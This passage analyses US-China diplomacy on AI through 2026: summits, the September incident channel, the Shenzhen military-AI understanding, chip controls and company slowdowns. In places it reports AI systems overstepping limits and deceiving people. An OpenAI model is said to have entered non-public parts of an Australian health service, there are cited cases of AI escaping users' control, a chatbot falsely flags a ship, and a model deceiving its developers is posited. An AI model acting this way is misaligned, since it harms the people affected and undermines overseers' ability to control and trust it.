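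Fear could even lead a government to attack its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how American generals and writers called for preventive war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities. After an AI disaster, a government that thought its rival was about to repeat the mistake might likewise prefer sabotage to years of negotiation.

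The kind of accident therefore matters as much as its size. Rivals would be most likely to cooperate after an accident in which a system escaped careful developers and was of no use to any government, but nobody can choose what the first serious accident will be. Governments can prepare by agreeing on whom to call, what evidence to share and which activities to suspend while they investigate. Such plans would not remove the temptation to race, but they would save negotiators some of the months they otherwise spend working out where to begin.

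## What states have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, governments have signed declarations about AI, set up institutes to test it and created a United Nations panel to study it. In 2026 the United States and China also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and American officials reported an understanding on military use. None of these agreements limits how fast a country may develop AI.

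### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The attending countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Different groups of countries endorsed later texts.

| Text | Date | Who accepted it | Notable absences | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
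| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | None | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | China | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | Signatories include the United States, Britain and the European Union | China | Yes, on countries that ratify it |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | No |
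| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | United States, China | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | None | No |

The Council of Europe convention, the only binding text, protects human rights and democracy. But on security, the hardest subject, it excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security.

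Governments came closest to agreeing on a limit on AI risks at the Seoul summit. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. But the Paris summit focused on investment and public benefits and set no thresholds. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, so a company under pressure can raise it.

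Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 ten members formed an international network of such institutes. The members compare methods and test models together, much as the computer incident response teams in FIRST share information. China is not a member. Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes still depend largely on companies' willingness to let them test models.

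In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In the RAND model, one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to start a race. The panel can help governments form similar estimates, but it cannot inspect anyone or tell governments what to do.

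### The September agreement between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed only in 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue.

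A near miss may have helped. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises a CNN report of 18 September about an incident that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had aircraft in the air and were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident.

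Two days after CNN's report, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Huxiu infers from the dates that the near miss prompted the talks, but neither government has linked the two, and planning for an AI dialogue had begun by July.

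Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US government then published its list of results in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording and the same Chinese text, taken from the State Council's website.

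| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

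The American and Chinese texts list nearly identical commitments, which is good evidence that both governments made them. The main difference is the name of the dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" (SI) as a general term for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not. An American official who mentions SI may therefore mean any AI system, so the dialogue's name does not show that the two governments have discussed AI far more capable than people.

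### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public documents do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. There is also no provision for checking whether an alert is true or whether a country has left an incident unreported.

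The reporting threshold matters because AI incidents are common. Huxiu cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which recorded 306 cases of AI escaping its users' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. That is far too many for a crisis line. But if each government reports only what it considers serious, the other cannot tell whether silence means that nothing happened. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

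A recent case shows how hard the decision to report an incident could be. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence operation. An early warning could have prevented that suspicion, but American officials would first have had to know about the incident and judge it serious enough to report.

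Suppose a country that stays silent about such an incident faces a 25 per cent chance that its rival will discover it and mistake it for an attack, at a loss of 20 to the country. The expected loss from silence is then 5. Suppose an alert brings a certain loss of 2 because it reveals something about the country's models. If a rival that disbelieved the alert were no more suspicious than before, sending one would be worthwhile as long as the rival was more than 40 per cent likely to believe it. If a rival that disbelieved the alert always assumed an attack, that threshold would rise to 85 per cent. With these illustrative numbers, a country might stay silent even about a genuine accident unless both sides had agreed beforehand what evidence would be convincing.

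EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who similarly warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. These could also give officials practice before they have to interpret a real alert.

The channel is less likely to help with accidents that stay inside a laboratory, such as a new model deceiving its developers. Even with a promise to report "incidents", reporting such an accident would mainly benefit the rival.

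### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only major military actions or operations.

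The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but a government that wanted its rival to rely on such a promise would normally state it publicly, as both governments did in 2024 with the narrower promise on nuclear weapons.

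BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account explains what the guardrails would be, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new commitment.

The military understanding would be very hard to verify. An outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it, and a government could change the software that controls a weapon without moving any equipment. The term "involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer checks the evidence for each target or approves a list of a thousand targets in a few minutes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out in its headline that neither side has explained how the arrangement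 would work.

In the incident with the Chinese ship, a person asked the chatbot for the analysis and other people acted on its answer, so American forces would have satisfied a rule that required only human involvement. The operation stopped because someone questioned the evidence. A rule requiring an independent check of AI-generated intelligence before any use of force would more directly address the danger of acting on faulty analysis, though compliance would be just as hard to verify.

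The conditions that separated earlier successes from failures help to show what has been achieved.

| | Visible harm to all sides | Checkable terms | Few key players | Existing draft or body | No decisive gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| A limit on AI development (not agreed) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

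The channel is most like the 1963 hotline, which also required neither side to give up any weapons. The military understanding is harder to classify, because a state might gain an advantage in a fast-moving battle by using weapons without waiting for human approval. Of the three, only a limit on development would change the race to AGI, and neither government has proposed one in these talks.

### Chip controls and rival coalitions

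On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence.

The United States was also organising its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration under which partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain cooperate on the chips, minerals and energy that AI requires. India joined in February 2026. China has been building a coalition too. According to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

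The chip controls do not break any agreement, so they are not defection in that sense. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said before the September summit that chip controls were not on the agenda, and neither government promised to leave the other's supplies alone. A Chinese official could still reasonably take the controls as a sign that the United States intends to race.

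The restrictions don't look much like bargaining either. To bargain with a restriction, a government has to say what it would accept in exchange for lifting it, and Washington has made no such offer in public. After the summit, Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and said that remote access had been curtailed. He also argued that American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

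The controls are better described as insurance. If the dialogue fails, they should leave the United States further ahead than it would otherwise have been. But they also make failure more likely, because they reduce what the United States gains from mutual restraint and give China more reason to mistrust it. China has its own insurance in the export controls it put on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. Bessent has noted that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s while they try to develop their own chips. If they succeed, the American controls will lose much of their value, both as insurance and as something to trade.

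### What each government says about the danger

Public statements give some clues about which game each government thinks it is in.

| Who | Statement | Payoff it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Slowing down would help China catch up | S is low |
| Bessent, September | If China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" | S is very low |
| Bessent, November | The two countries share risks and should work together to reduce them | R may be higher than P |
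| Xi, September | The two countries may compete but "may cooperate even more" | R is higher than P |
| *Qiushi*, November | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival | The shared danger, c, is high |

In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. His argument that slowing down would help China, however, is an objection to holding back alone. Holding back alone brings the worst payoff (S) in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so his argument does not show whether he would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

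Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). But in a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

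These statements fit a government that wants to win the race while avoiding accidents. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and a country that expects to win an all-out race may be in deadlock, with no reason to accept a limit. It can still gain from a channel that prevents an accidental war. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, set another boundary when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

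Chinese leaders speak more readily about the danger. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries should not guard against each other. In November, the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

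If Chinese leaders believe this, they may be in a stag hunt. But a country that is behind has a reason to call for cooperation even if it does not fear AI, because mutual restraint would stop the country ahead from extending its lead. Xi's appeal for the two countries not to guard against each other is also an argument against chip controls. The *Qiushi* essay is somewhat better evidence than his remarks to Trump, since the journal's main readers are party officials, but an official who supports Chinese proposals for global governance could also use it to promote them. A sacrifice by China, such as limiting its own developers whether or not the United States did the same, would be stronger evidence.

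### Calls from AI companies to slow down

Some of the strongest calls for restraint have come from AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown at the company as part of his call for "pacing the frontier". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also slowed his company's development and wrote that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. According to ABC News, an Anthropic researcher resigned that month over what he saw as reckless risks, and one of the company's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 per cent. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council.

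Slowing down alone has limits. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security, and a leading company has less reason to stay slow as its rivals catch up. Companies also benefit from a reputation for caution, and a slowdown by the leading ones could protect their position if governments then imposed the same pace on everyone.

The companies' promises do not bind the American government, and Chinese officials cannot easily check them. A company could delay releases while continuing to improve its internal models. The calls may still have helped diplomacy by making the danger harder to ignore. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns. But Trump did not change Washington's position on speed, and he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because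 he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Whether diplomacy is keeping pace

The diplomacy of 2026 was quick by historical standards, but AI changed quickly too.

| Date in 2026 | Diplomacy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing | |
| 9 June | | Anthropic releases a model of the same class for general use |
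| 21 July | Reuters reports plans for an AI dialogue | |
| 25–26 September | The two governments announce the dialogue and channel | |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | |
| 5 December | | Anthropic and OpenAI announce the cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased models found |

The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about two months after the first report that one was planned. In a similar period that spring, a class of model went from restricted access to general release. Ten weeks after the September announcement, neither government had published a threshold for alerts. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on the 1963 hotline, but they had its technical terms ready when they signed.

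Diplomacy compares less well with AI progress over a longer period. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would have increased about 35-fold in the three years between the Bletchley summit and the Shenzhen meeting. Over the same period, the United States and China went from declaring that AI could cause catastrophic harm to agreeing to tell each other about some incidents. Task length does not measure danger directly, but an agreement based on what models can do now may soon be out of date.

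The number of meetings between the United States and China gives the institutionalist case stronger support. Bessent said in his November speech that American and Chinese leaders had never met face to face so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The two governments have also created a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communication. These arrangements give each side something to lose if relations break down. But neither government has said that the other would lose its tariff cuts if it broke a commitment on AI, and many of the contacts depend on the two leaders getting along.

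Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thinks regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, he points to the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management. There is little public sign of such contact on AI yet. The September texts scheduled an exchange for November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue.

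Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up much of the meeting, because the two sides still have to finalise the tariff cuts and decide what happens to their tariff truce. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment is more likely to come from the two leaders' own talks. Even a short joint list of incidents that require an alert, with a named office on each side to receive the alerts, would make the September promise much easier to keep.
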